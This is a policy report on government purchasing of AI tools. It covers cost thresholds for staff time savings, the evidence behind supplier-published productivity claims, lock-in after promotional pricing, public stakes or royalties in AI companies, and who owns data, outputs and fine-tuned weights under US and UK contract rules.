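These thresholds are fairly low, but they hold only if the time saved is counted after subtracting the time spent checking the model's work, and if staff put all of it to good use. If only half of it turns into useful work, the thresholds double, to six minutes for light users and about 35 for heavy ones. Staff who never use their licence also raise the average time the others must save, because the agency has already paid to train them.

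Even an agency that passes the threshold spends less only if it hires fewer people, ends a contract or stops paying for older software. Otherwise the public benefits from faster or better service, which can be well worth paying for but is not the kind of saving that GSA's dollar totals suggest.

### How good the evidence of benefits is

The most detailed published result comes from Utah, which gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to 34 developers in ten agencies for a four-week pilot. By the end, 71% (about 24 people) reported saving at least 20 hours, or roughly an hour per working day. That is well above the heavy-use threshold in the example.

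The design is weak, though. The developers estimated their own savings, and Anthropic, which published the results, mentions no comparison group. People are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without a tool, especially one they enjoy using. Four weeks is also too short to show whether the new code costs more to maintain later. Programming suits these tools unusually well, so the result is weak evidence of what they would save a caseworker or policy adviser.

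In one of OpenAI's examples, Georgia's revenue department cut the time needed to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. If the two weeks were measured from start to finish, the form may have spent most of that time waiting in a queue. The department would then have processed the form faster but saved far less than two weeks of work. Two weeks is also the maximum, so the usual time may have been shorter.

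Constantin describes a translation project in Minnesota that gives a somewhat better comparison. Linguists there use ChatGPT for a first draft and then check it, and work that used to take weeks now takes less than 48 hours. That time includes the human checking, which claims about drafting speed often leave out. OpenAI reports that most "initial reports" on the public-health literature at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took less than 30 minutes, compared with days or months for earlier reviews, but an expert still has to verify an initial report before anyone acts on it. Of the experts who took part, 92% reported a gain in productivity, but OpenAI does not say how large the gain was.

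Some benefits can't be measured in minutes saved per user. A federal security team used Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find and fix, in about two days, a flaw that would have let an attacker take over a critical system. Human testers had missed it a month earlier. Preventing one attack could save enough money to cover the cost of a great many tokens, so an evaluation based only on how much time staff say they save could miss the most valuable uses. In North Carolina, the state treasurer's department used ChatGPT to identify millions of dollars in potential unclaimed property. Returning that money would benefit residents, but it would not reduce the cost of government.

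These are all successes that suppliers chose to publish. They show that the tools can produce large gains on particular tasks, but not what the average effect is across an agency, because suppliers have no reason to report the offices where the tools made little difference.

An agency that cannot train everyone at once can find out more at little extra cost by choosing at random who gets access first, then comparing the cases each group completes and the errors each group makes. GSA advises agencies to start with a small group of users and measure the results, but the promotional prices encouraged the opposite. At $1 per agency, there was no financial reason to leave anyone out, and an agency that gives everyone the tool on the same day has no comparison group.

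### Do cheap first years buy lock-in?

The main objection to the promotional prices is that taxpayers will pay for them later. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, expects suppliers to embed their services in agencies' operations and eventually charge more, according to Briefly's *AI bigwigs bow to US gov't demands on pricing*. Some federal officials also worry about what will happen when the discounts end.

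An agency will change supplier only if the lower price elsewhere covers the cost of moving. In the example above, moving costs $240 per user, so over a two-year contract the existing supplier can charge up to $120 a year more than an equally good rival before the agency gains by leaving. That premium is two-thirds for a light user, whose tokens cost $180 a year, and about 3% for a heavy user, although heavy users have usually built more of their work around the tool and would cost more to move.

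A cheap first year can still be a good deal for the buyer. Suppliers that expect to earn more later compete for the customer now by giving up some of that future profit as an early discount. An agency can save money if it takes the discount and stays able to leave, but it loses money if it plans its work as if the first price were permanent.

GSA does not really dispute the sequence critics describe. Smeltzer said in August 2026 that OneGov prices "will eventually increase". Warren Blankenship, another GSA official, called the limited-time offers "a first step" towards direct contracts with the suppliers. But GSA says on its website that OneGov does not create lock-in, because agencies choose their own products and must still follow the usual ordering rules, including getting quotes.

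The new terms support GSA's case in some respects. OpenAI and Anthropic require no minimum spend, so an agency can stop using either tool without paying for what it no longer needs. Five companies now sell rival tools through OneGov. Smeltzer argued that a supplier that raised its price sharply might end up with "five users instead of 3.4 million users". Some OneGov offers also make it cheaper to leave a supplier. Microsoft has waived its egress fees, which cloud companies charge customers for moving data out, and Google has halved some of its own.

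With no minimum spend, an agency doesn't have to pay for a tool it doesn't use, but it can still overpay for one it depends on. Switching may be hard because staff have saved instructions, connected the tool to their files or built procedures around it. A replacement also has to pass a security review. GSA requires cloud suppliers to hold authorisation from FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, or to be in the process of getting it, so an agency may be able to switch to fewer suppliers than the catalogue lists. Even USAi, GSA's own platform for evaluating AI tools, now charges a fee and passes on the cost of use.

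Competition for individual orders is not guaranteed either. Wilkinson points to a sole-source award, one made without competing offers, from the health department to Anthropic. There can be good reasons for such an award, but having four other suppliers does little to hold down the price of an order they never bid on.

A discount can lead to a long commitment. The Department of Transportation chose Google Workspace, a set of office tools, under a five-year contract worth $89 million. Executives at Google and the reseller Carahsoft said the OneGov savings made the contract possible, according to FedScoop. The department has more than 50,000 workers to move, so the contract costs roughly $350 per worker a year. The first users moved in about 22 days, which suggests that large agencies can change suppliers faster than critics assume. But leaving Google after five years may be harder than this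 move, which had a discount and the supplier's help.

The end of the $1 offers was an early test of both arguments. When OpenAI and Anthropic began to charge by the token, agencies could still get Gemini, Grok and Perplexity for less than a dollar, so both companies evidently expected enough customers to stay. Perhaps they were confident that their models were better, or perhaps they expected switching to be too much trouble. The prices alone don't show which, and usage in the first months of metered pricing will be more informative. If usage falls sharply, Smeltzer was right that agencies can leave, and much of the earlier use was probably worth less than it costs now. If usage stays high, agencies either value the tools at the new price or find them hard to give up. Agencies that use Gemini will face the same choice after 28 February 2027 unless Google extends its offer a third time.

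## Should the public receive a share of an AI company's profits?

Besides paying AI companies fees, public bodies fund research, lend money, guarantee loans, supply land, power and computing, and open up data that no company could collect alone. If a company they support does very well, taxpayers have some claim to the gain, much as a private backer would. A discount benefits the state only when it buys from the company. Other terms could give the state an investor's return, but they can also leave a government owning part of a company that it regulates.

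The sums are large, though often loosely stated. Privacy International cites a British commitment of £1 billion for AI infrastructure and a European Union plan to "mobilise" €200 billion, which includes money the EU hopes to attract from private investors. The US government has mostly backed the industries that AI depends on, such as chips and critical minerals. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists loans, share purchases and long-term partnerships, some of which include a promise to buy a company's future output.

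### What the state could take in return

| Form of return | How it pays | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shares (equity) | Dividends, or a gain when the state sells | The state loses what it paid for them |
| Warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) | The gap between the fixed price and a higher market price | The state loses only what it gave for the warrants |
| Royalty or revenue share | A percentage of sales, even in years without profit | Payments stop, but the state keeps what it has received |
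| Profit share | A percentage of profit | It may never have paid anything |
| Free capacity | Computing time or model use that public bodies would otherwise buy | The service stops |
| Repayable grant | The grant itself, sometimes with a premium, once the project earns money | The state loses the grant |

A loan guarantee usually costs the state nothing while the company is healthy, but if the company defaults, the state has to repay the lender. A government that guarantees a data-centre loan without a fee or warrants therefore risks a loss without sharing in any gain.

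A share of OpenAI's profits would have paid the public nothing in 2025, when the company had a net loss of $38.5 billion, according to figures from the writer Ed Zitron that Fortune reported. A royalty on sales would have paid something that year, but it would have taken cash from a company that was already losing money. Public ownership of shares in the company would not drain its cash in this way, but it may give the public no cash for years, until the company pays a dividend or the state sells its shares.

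### A stake, a royalty and a discount compared

Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion today. If it succeeds, it is worth $3 trillion after five years and has made $750 billion in sales over that time. If it fails, it closes after three years with $80 billion in total sales and nothing left for shareholders. The government uses $1 billion of the company's services a year, at list price, for as long as the company operates. The example leaves out inflation, interest and tax, and assumes that the company issues no new shares.

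| What the government gets | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A 2% stake, donated | $60 billion | Nothing |
| A 2% stake, bought today for $10 billion | $50 billion gain | $10 billion loss |
| A 2% royalty on sales | $15 billion | $1.6 billion |
| A 50% discount on its own use | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

If the company succeeds, the stake is worth by far the most. The discount would match it only if the government used $120 billion of services over the five years, or $24 billion a year. If the government has to buy the stake, the company's chance of success must be at least one in six for the government to break even on average.

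The comparison makes the stake look better than it is, because 2% of the shares costs the existing owners more than 2% of sales, and a company would ask for more in exchange. A royalty of 8% of sales would cost the company the same $60 billion as the stake in the success scenario, and it would bring in $6.4 billion in the failure scenario, where the shares pay nothing. But a royalty that high would be a heavy charge on a struggling company and might make failure more likely.

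New share issues can also shrink the government's stake. AI developers raise money often, and if this company increased its number of shares by a quarter, the government's 2% would fall to 1.6%, worth $48 billion instead of $60 billion. A state that takes shares can ask for the right to buy into later funding rounds, but it would have to pay for the new shares.

### OpenAI's offer to the US government

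In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen, including people with no other investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings. The proposal appears in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first raised the idea of a government stake with the Trump administration in 2025.

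By July, OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. Other reports gave a range of 1% to 5%. OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would not pay for them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.

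Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage of its shares. The shares would go into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. Officials had also discussed putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", government-backed savings accounts for children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

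The main rival plan, Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of 50% of their equity to a fund run by a seven-member commission. The government would also get voting rights and seats on company boards. According to Fortune (2026), Altman told Sanders that he too wanted the public to own equity in AI companies but could not support 50%.

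The two plans would pay households very different amounts. Sanders's office values its fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay each American $1,000 a year. For about 340 million people, that is almost 5% of the fund each year. At the same rate, the 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each person about $6 a year. The amount would rise if other companies joined or OpenAI's value grew, but a 5% stake in one company won't replace anyone's wages. Sanders's figure is less certain, because companies or their shareholders might challenge a compulsory transfer in court, and half of a company's shares might be worth less to investors once the government controlled them.

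President Trump was enthusiastic about the idea, saying in June that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Vice President JD Vance said the president preferred equity to cash payouts. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that some investors thought OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt, and that one who had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, said the government should just tax the companies.

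Sebastian Mallaby suggested a commercial motive in a Council on Foreign Relations podcast (Patterson and Mallaby, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*). OpenAI was losing money and preparing to sell shares to the public, he argued, and having the government as a shareholder would signal to investors that federal contracts were likely to follow. Mallaby is guessing at Altman's reasons, but he identifies something the company could gain from giving shares away. A donated stake costs the Treasury no cash, but it can still be expensive if the government gives the company contracts or lenient treatment in return.

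The talks were "very preliminary" in early July, according to Axios, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service reported at the end of August that no details of the White House discussions had been made public as of July. Based on these reports, the offer is a proposal without published terms, so a public body should not count it as income.

### Intel's shares and Nvidia's sales

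The favourite example of supporters of public equity is the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, into 9.9% of the company. It paid $20.47 a share, or $8.9 billion in all. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, which made the stake worth more than $40 billion on paper.

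Chip shares rose generally over that period, though Mallaby says Intel rose far more than the main semiconductor index. He doubts that the government will sell its stake, in which case taxpayers may never see the money. The rise in Intel's share price shows that the investment did well, but the grants were originally meant to create jobs, and Mallaby estimates that Intel has cut about 15% of its workforce since the government took its stake.

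Under the terms reported in 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD instead agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. On $10 billion of sales, that would be $1.5 billion. The government receives cash as the sales happen and has no capital to lose.

But the government gave Intel money, whereas it gave the two chipmakers permission to sell. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from rivals. Taking 15% of the price does not make a dangerous sale safe, and there was little reason to restrict sales that were harmless. The revenue share also gives the Treasury a reason to approve the next sale. Intel's deal is the better model for a public return because the state was already putting money at risk.

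Both are part of a wider change in American policy. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks these deals at the Council on Foreign Relations, has counted 30 announced government stakes worth $26.7 billion across several departments. Rebecca Patterson, the podcast's other host, contrasts them with the rescues after the 2008 financial crisis, when the government owned about 60% of General Motors and 92% of the insurer AIG. Congress had approved those rescues, and the government sold its last shares within about five years. No single law covers the new stakes as a portfolio, and it isn't clear when the government would sell them.

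### Public investment outside the United States

Other governments have put money into AI developers more directly. In 2026 the UK launched a £500 million venture fund to support domestic AI start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI. Venture investors expect many of their companies to fail and rely on a few large successes, so one company's collapse does not show that the fund has wasted public money.

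China has invested in companies through government-backed venture funds for more than a decade, and these investments often give the state a say in a company's decisions. Among Chinese AI firms with both government and private venture money, the government had invested first in 71%, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. Private investors may have taken the public money as a sign of the company's quality or of the state's willingness to support it.

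Canada's support for Cohere's computing project is harder to classify because the government called it an investment, but calling it that does not entitle taxpayers to any of Cohere's later profits. They would need shares, a royalty or a repayment clause, and a government that announces a public "investment" should say which of these it has received. Singapore's position is clearer because its sovereign wealth fund holds a stake in Anthropic.

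### What public data is worth

Governments find data harder to price than their other contributions. A hospital's records or a laboratory's measurements may have taken decades to collect, but copying them costs almost nothing, and one company's use does not stop another from using them.

In the best-known British case, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, agreed in 2015 to give Google-owned DeepMind the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to build and test Streams, an app that alerted clinicians to signs of acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken data protection law, in part because it had not told patients enough about how it would use their records.

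The trust's return was a useful app, a form of free or cheap capacity. Such a return lasts only as long as the supplier maintains the service, and Google announced in 2021 that it would shut Streams down. Patients did not get a payment through the courts either. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal refused to revive a claim against Google and DeepMind brought on behalf of the people whose records the trust had shared. A royalty would not have fixed the trust's main failure, because being paid does not release a hospital from its duty to inform patients.

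English health policy has since become more explicit about value. Under principles that the Department of Health and Social Care published in 2019, NHS organisations should agree fair terms for themselves and for the NHS as a whole, and protect the value of the data they share. Under the same principles, they may not sign exclusive deals for raw NHS data. The principles do not set a price or a standard percentage, so each trust must still negotiate with a company that probably knows more about what the data could earn.

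The European Union has leaned towards charging only enough to cover costs. Under its 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space, the public bodies that give researchers and companies access to health data may charge fees, but the fees must be in proportion to the cost of making the data available. This keeps data affordable for universities and small firms, but a company might pay no more even if it earns billions from the data.

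A royalty would avoid that problem, because a user pays only after earning something. It is practical for a single product, such as a diagnostic tool trained mainly on one hospital's scans. For a general-purpose model trained on thousands of sources, no one can estimate with much confidence how much revenue comes from one dataset. A public body could instead ask for a fixed fee, free use of the resulting model or publication of the results. Google DeepMind's memorandum with the UK provides for none of these.

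### Can a government own part of a company and regulate it?

A government that owns shares in an AI company could lose money when its regulators delay a product. Suppose the US government held 5% of OpenAI, and a decision to hold back a dangerous model cut the company's value by a tenth. At the March valuation, the government's stake would fall by about $4.3 billion. That is a small sum for the federal government and could be far less than the harm a dangerous model might do. The greater pressure to release the model would probably be political, especially if millions of households had been promised a dividend.

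The conflict is already visible in the talks. Less than a week before the 5% proposal became public, OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. Altman is also understood to have discussed the stake with Lutnick, among other officials, and Lutnick's department includes CAISI, which tests frontier models. Some critics call the offer a bribe, according to *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (Hof, 2026). There is no evidence that OpenAI received easier treatment in return, but the public would have trouble telling whether an approval was sound or self-interested.

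Favouritism in purchasing is a better-documented risk. After the government bought a stake in Intel, Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies and asked them to consider Intel for their next chips, according to a New York Times report that Mallaby described. A chief executive may find it hard to ignore such a request from an official who controls export licences. If the government owned part of one AI developer, rivals bidding for a federal contract could reasonably suspect it of favouring its own company.

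Governments can also overpay. They often invest where private investors have declined to, sometimes for good reasons such as security of supply, and officials do not lose their own money if the price is too high. Intel's rise does not show whether governments tend to overpay, because it is one success among 30 deals, and most of the others are recent.

In reply, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of the government's stakes overlook their civic benefits. Supporters also reply, more practically, that a government could hold non-voting shares, which pay like ordinary shares but give no say in how the company is run. An independent fund could hold these shares. Ministers could not instruct its managers, and the law would require it to publish its holdings. If every leading developer contributed equally, as Altman suggests,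 the government would also have less reason to favour one of them.

Non-voting shares stop ministers from running the company, but its value could still influence their decisions. An independent fund helps more, if the regulator's staff and budget are unconnected to the fund's returns. Equal stakes across the industry reduce favouritism between developers, but as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out, the government would still have a financial reason to help these companies grow. Foreign developers, start-ups and open-weight projects outside the fund could lose out.

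Sanders's bill takes the opposite approach by giving the public votes and board seats. That control may be worth having if the aim is to make companies more cautious. But the government would then help make decisions that its own regulators review, and a later administration could use the votes to speed up releases.

Taxation avoids much of this. Corporate income tax already gives the state a share of profits without choosing a company, negotiating a price or joining a board. It applies to competitors on the same terms, although it too gives the Treasury an interest in the industry's growth. But a company with large early losses can usually set them against later profits, so it may pay little tax for years while its shareholders grow rich. A tax on tokens would raise money sooner, but it would fall on every use of AI, including by schools and small firms.

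The case for a special public return is therefore strongest where taxpayers bear a risk for the company that they do not bear for others, such as through an early grant or a loan guarantee. Warrants or a repayable grant suit these cases because they pay out if the company succeeds and need not give ministers control. The government should not take a share where it contributes only permission to release or export a product.

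## Who owns the inputs, the outputs and the models made for government?

A public body that pays for an AI system usually owns some parts of it and licenses others. Different parties make and pay for those parts, so a contract that gives the buyer "the intellectual property" leaves many questions of ownership open. Owning a model is also different from being able to use it, since a ministry can use a model for years without owning any of it, or own weights that it has no way to run.

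### The layers of an AI project

The table shows the usual position when a public body pays a supplier to adapt a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not release.

| Layer | Usual owner | Who may use it | When the contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer | The public body, while it pays | Access stops |
| Prompts and documents | The public body | The supplier, to provide the service | The supplier should return or delete them |
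| Outputs | Usually the public body, so far as anyone can own them | The public body, within any licence limits | The public body keeps what it saved |
| Logs and usage records | Often not stated; each side controls its own copies | Both, for different purposes | The supplier may keep its copies for a time |
| Fine-tuned weights | Either side, depending on the contract | The public body, through the supplier's service | They are usually useless without the base model |
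| Test sets | Whoever wrote them, unless the contract differs | Whoever holds a copy, within the contract | The owner can reuse them on another model |
| Tools built around the model | The supplier for standard tools, either side for custom ones | The public body, under a licence or as owner | The public body can keep them running only if it has the code and the rights |

Contracts differ most on outputs and fine-tuned weights. The terms for general chatbots usually give customers ownership of outputs, but Bowne found that firms selling AI commonly license the output along with the software, for a limited time and number of users. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reads the Amazon Bedrock terms as giving customers ownership of a custom model but not of the underlying weights.

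A test set is a set of questions with approved answers that an agency uses to check whether a model does the job. In its guidance, the White House budget office tells agencies to keep test data away from the supplier, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). A supplier that has seen the questions can train its model to answer them correctly, which makes the test much less useful.

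### How the US Defense Department divides rights

The Defense Department has unusually detailed rules on rights in work done under its contracts. It calls these "data rights", but they cover software too. The department gets a licence, and the contractor keeps every right it does not grant. The type of licence generally depends on who paid for the development. The version of the rules in force since February 2026, DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, has four standard categories of licence.

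| Category | Who paid for development | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government alone | Use, change or publish the work for any purpose, and let others do so |
| Government purpose rights | Both | Use it freely inside government, and share it outside for government work only |
| Limited rights (technical data) | The contractor alone | Use it inside government, and share it outside only in a few cases, such as emergency repairs |
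| Restricted rights (software) | The contractor alone | Run it on one computer at a time, make backups and modify it |

Suppose a company spends $8 million on a mapping program and the department adds $2 million. The department gets government purpose rights, so it can give the code to a rival company and pay it to maintain the program, but the rival cannot sell the program to airlines. Under the department's earlier standard clause, *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), only the original contractor may use such work commercially for a set period, normally five years. After that, the government's rights become unlimited.

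The department would get the same category of rights whether it had paid $100,000 or $9.9 million. To limit this effect, officials apply the funding test to the smallest part of the software they can practically separate, such as a single routine. A company that paid for one routine itself can therefore protect it, even if the government paid for everything else. Civilian agencies have a similar system, but without the government purpose category.

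The four categories do not apply to commercial software, which the department buys under the licence the supplier customarily offers the public. The department can negotiate for more rights, but it may not require the supplier to give up any. Most chatbots and coding tools are commercial software, so negotiations start from the developer's terms. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) points out that many agencies get AI as an upgrade to software they already license, such as Microsoft Copilot. They would have to reopen the whole agreement to change the AI terms.

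### Why machine learning fits the categories badly

The funding test assumes someone builds a product and then delivers it. In machine learning, a company may supply an algorithm it paid for, and the department may supply the data. Training then changes the model into something neither side had before. Several of the 15 people Bowne interviewed at AI firms said this makes the traditional rules clumsy, if not obsolete.

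It isn't clear whether data the department supplies counts as government funding. Bowne reads the rules as giving the department government purpose rights when its contribution includes data supplied at its own expense. But the 2026 rules define mixed funding by the costs charged to a government contract, and those may not include the cost of a dataset the department already owned. The department's rights in the same model could therefore depend on which reading applies.

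It is also harder to separate the government-funded parts of a model than those of ordinary software. A programmer can point to the routine the government paid for, but fine-tuning can slightly adjust nearly all of a model's weights, so there may be no distinct set that the government funded. Under *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), the government keeps its rights in the "unchanged portions" of earlier software that a contractor builds into a new version. If the contractor trains a government-funded model further at its own expense, hardly any of the old weights may be unchanged, so this rule may preserve few of the government's rights.

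Restricted rights suit large language models least, because they cover use on only one computer at a time. A large language model normally runs on many chips at once and serves thousands of people, so such a licence would be close to useless unless the contract widened it.

The definition of software adds another uncertainty because it excludes databases. A training dataset counts as a database, according to Law360's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights*, and a civilian agency can obtain the right to use one for any purpose inside government merely because the contractor used it to perform the contract. In defence contracts, the government obtains rights only once the contractor delivers the dataset, but an audit can count as delivery. A company could therefore give the government rights to its most valuable data without meaning to. Model weights are harder to classify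 because they are a list of numbers but work like a program.

Other transaction agreements let the parties write their own terms. For example, the department might take the right to run a trained model for three years and own the test results, while the company keeps its algorithm and promises not to reuse weights trained on military data. Ordinary defence contracts also allow special licences, but officials cannot accept less than limited or restricted rights. Ordinary research contracts can also oblige a firm to apply for patents on its inventions. Other transaction agreements can leave that duty out, and several of Bowne's interviewees said that many AI firms would rather keep their methods secret than publish them in a patent. However, GAO has found that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

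### Britain's starting point

British guidance gives more weight to who will use the work later than to who paid for it. The UK Government's *Intellectual Property Rights Guidance Note* (2023) sets out five options for intellectual property created under a contract. The Crown (central government) can own it, with or without a licence for the supplier to exploit it. Alternatively, the supplier can own it and license it to the Crown, either for the current service only or for wider public use. The fifth option adds a share of the supplier's revenue or profit to one of the other four.

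Supplier ownership is the starting point when the Crown has no clear reason to own the work. It is also the preferred option for software that runs on the supplier's servers, because the new code is hard to separate from the old. A fine-tuned closed model raises the same problem. But the guidance recommends against supplier ownership without Crown rights, and even the narrowest licence lets the buyer pass the work to an incoming supplier.

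Contracts in use follow this pattern to different degrees. *Call-Off Schedule 1 (Intellectual Property Rights)*, from Britain's central purchasing agency, GCA, includes an option under which the supplier owns everything new. *Schedule 6 (Intellectual Property Rights)* (2025), from a contract published on the Welsh procurement site Sell2Wales, gives the buyer an irrevocable, worldwide licence that can be transferred to anyone. The UK government's model contract, *Mid Tier Schedule 06 Intellectual Property Rights* (2025), has an option that lets the buyer ask for ownership of work the supplier has not exploited after three years.

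An American department that pays for all the development gets broad rights without having to predict how it will use them. A British department that chooses the narrow licence avoids paying for rights it never needed, but may later find that another department cannot use the work. Neither system is enough when a model depends on someone else's weights, because an irrevocable licence does not oblige a developer to keep its servers running.

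### A tax authority that owns weights it cannot run

Suppose a tax authority pays £2 million to fine-tune a closed model on 40,000 of its past rulings, so that the model can draft new ones. Turning the rulings into training and test questions with approved answers costs £1.5 million, and training the model and checking the results costs £500,000. Under the contract, the authority owns all new intellectual property.

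Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and leaving the base model unchanged. At two bytes per weight, a base model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, while an adapter with 100 million weights takes up 200 megabytes. The adapter is in effect a list of corrections to one particular model, so it can't be used without that model. It won't work on a rival's model or, usually, on the same developer's next one.

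The authority only rents access to the closed model, so it may own a file that it has never held. If the developer instead adjusts every weight, the result is a complete model that would run without the original. Handing over that model would give away most of the developer's base model, so the developer is very unlikely to agree.

One remedy is a licence to run the tuned model for a fixed period after the contract ends, at an agreed price. This gives the authority time to switch, and it costs the developer little if it still offers the base model to other customers. The licence is less useful if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the model for safety reasons. The British guidance reproduces a clause from a research competition that partly provides this remedy. It gives the buyer a licence to the new work and, at a fair market price, to any existing work needed to use the new work.

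Under an escrow agreement, a neutral company holds a copy of the software and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting it. A few of Bowne's interviewees praised the Defense Department for using escrow, because it protects the firm's secrets until then. A government could realistically ask a small firm with a specialised model to agree to this. A frontier developer would probably refuse, since its base model may be its most valuable asset and a second copy gives thieves another target. The tax authority would also need suitable chips and engineers to use the released copy.

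The authority could avoid the problem by fine-tuning an open-weight model and keeping a full copy. It would pay no licence fee for most such models, according to Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Versus Proprietary AI Models*, though it would pay for hosting and might get a less capable model. Open weights still come with a licence, and Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) advises organisations to confirm that it allows them to fine-tune the model and share the altered weights. It also warns that using a model internally may carry different obligations from building it into a product for customers. The tax authority should therefore check the licence again before it puts an internal drafting tool on its public website.

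The cheapest remedy is for the authority to own the training and test data instead of the weights. If the developer retires the base model every two years, the authority has to fine-tune a replacement twice in a six-year project. With its own data, it pays about £500,000 each time, or £1 million in total. Without the data, it may have to pay for everything again, at a cost of £4 million. The authority also gets a newer base model each time, which will often be better than the old one.

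For most public bodies, owning the data and having a short licence to keep running the old model is worth more than owning the weights. An open-weight base is better for a service that must not stop, or that must behave in exactly the same way for years. Even an authority that owns the data needs written permission to reuse any training answers the old model helped write, because developers' standard terms commonly forbid customers from using outputs to train a competing model.

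The contract should also forbid the supplier to use its copy of the tuned model for anyone else, and require the supplier to delete that copy when the contract ends. The copy may retain details from confidential rulings, and the supplier could offer it to tax advisers who want to know how the authority reasons.

### Copyright, sharing and infringement claims

When a supplier's terms give the customer ownership of outputs, the customer gets only the rights that exist, and in the United States there may be none. A federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to have copyright, so anyone can copy text that a model wrote alone. A person's own edits to that text can still have protection. British law does protect computer-generated works. A 1988 act treats the person who made the arrangements for creating the work as its author, but the government has consulted on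 ending this protection.

Copyright may not protect the weights either. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that the training process determines their values, and that the people who choose the data guide it only loosely. If courts agree, the tax authority could still enforce its ownership against the supplier under their contract. It would have a weaker claim against a stranger who obtained a copy, because it would have to rely on laws that protect secrets.

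A ministry usually needs permission to share material more than it needs the copyright, since it publishes much of what it writes. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used AI to assess damage to buildings from aerial photographs after disasters. Officials told GAO that they could not share the results with other federal and state partners because they had not obtained the rights to do so when they awarded the contract. One sentence in the contract could have let state officials who were helping with the recovery see the results. FEMA has since retired the tool.

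A public body also risks using outputs that copy someone else's work. Some companies offer to pay the legal costs of customers who face copyright claims over outputs, according to The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*. This is a form of indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses if a third party sues. Exceptions can limit the protection, and an obvious one would be for outputs from fine-tuned models.

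Suppose a publisher complains that one of the tax authority's drafts reproduces a page of the publisher's tax manual. The model may have learned the page from the developer's training data, or from commentary that the authority's staff added to the training set. A fair contract makes each side responsible for the material it supplied, but the page's source may be hard to prove, so the authority should keep a record of everything it supplied. It should not expect an indemnity with an open-weight model that it downloads free of charge.

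In return, developers may ask for an indemnity in their standard terms. US federal agencies generally cannot give an open-ended one, because the law forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided.

### Training on data and learning from records

Public bodies often ask suppliers to promise not to train on their data. This promise bars a supplier from using an agency's documents, questions and answers to adjust a model's weights, but it may not stop the supplier from learning from them in other ways.

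The tax authority's supplier could see from its records that auditors reject 30% of the model's answers about value added tax, and that questions about film-industry reliefs triple every March. It could then write its own tax questions, train its next model on them and sell the improved product to accountants. The supplier would have kept its promise not to train on government data, even though it learned what to improve from the authority's use of the model. The surge in questions about film reliefs might also be sensitive, since it suggests whom the authority is investigating.

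A ban on learning from usage records would prevent this, but a complete ban would be impractical because the supplier has to count tokens for billing and needs some records to repair faults and detect misuse. A contract can allow those uses, set a deletion date and forbid all others. GSA's contract language for its USAi platform similarly limits suppliers' access to chat records, according to GAO.

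The authority may decide to let the supplier learn something. Its own staff also benefit if the supplier fixes the tax errors, and it could ask for a lower price in exchange. The authority should make that decision knowingly, but if the contract mentions only training, the supplier makes it instead.

### Do broad rights drive firms away?

Developers say that they own the inputs, the outputs and the models. Intellectual property was the most common topic in Bowne's interviews, and several people said their firms would refuse any contract that gave the department unlimited or government purpose rights. One chief executive avoided defence work because of "pitfalls you don't even think about". For example, if a firm forgets to mark its software, the department may treat it as free to release, and the firm normally has six months to ask for a correction.

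These 15 people had an interest in better terms, and Bowne finished the study in February 2023, before most governments had bought a chatbot. Firms' statements about what they would refuse are also weaker evidence than actual refusals. But an executive at a traditional defence contractor described two recent tenders that demanded broad rights on the first day, and called such tenders an easy "no bid". The British guidance similarly warns that tighter restrictions on the supplier will probably raise the price, and that Crown ownership may deter small firms that rely on reselling the same idea.

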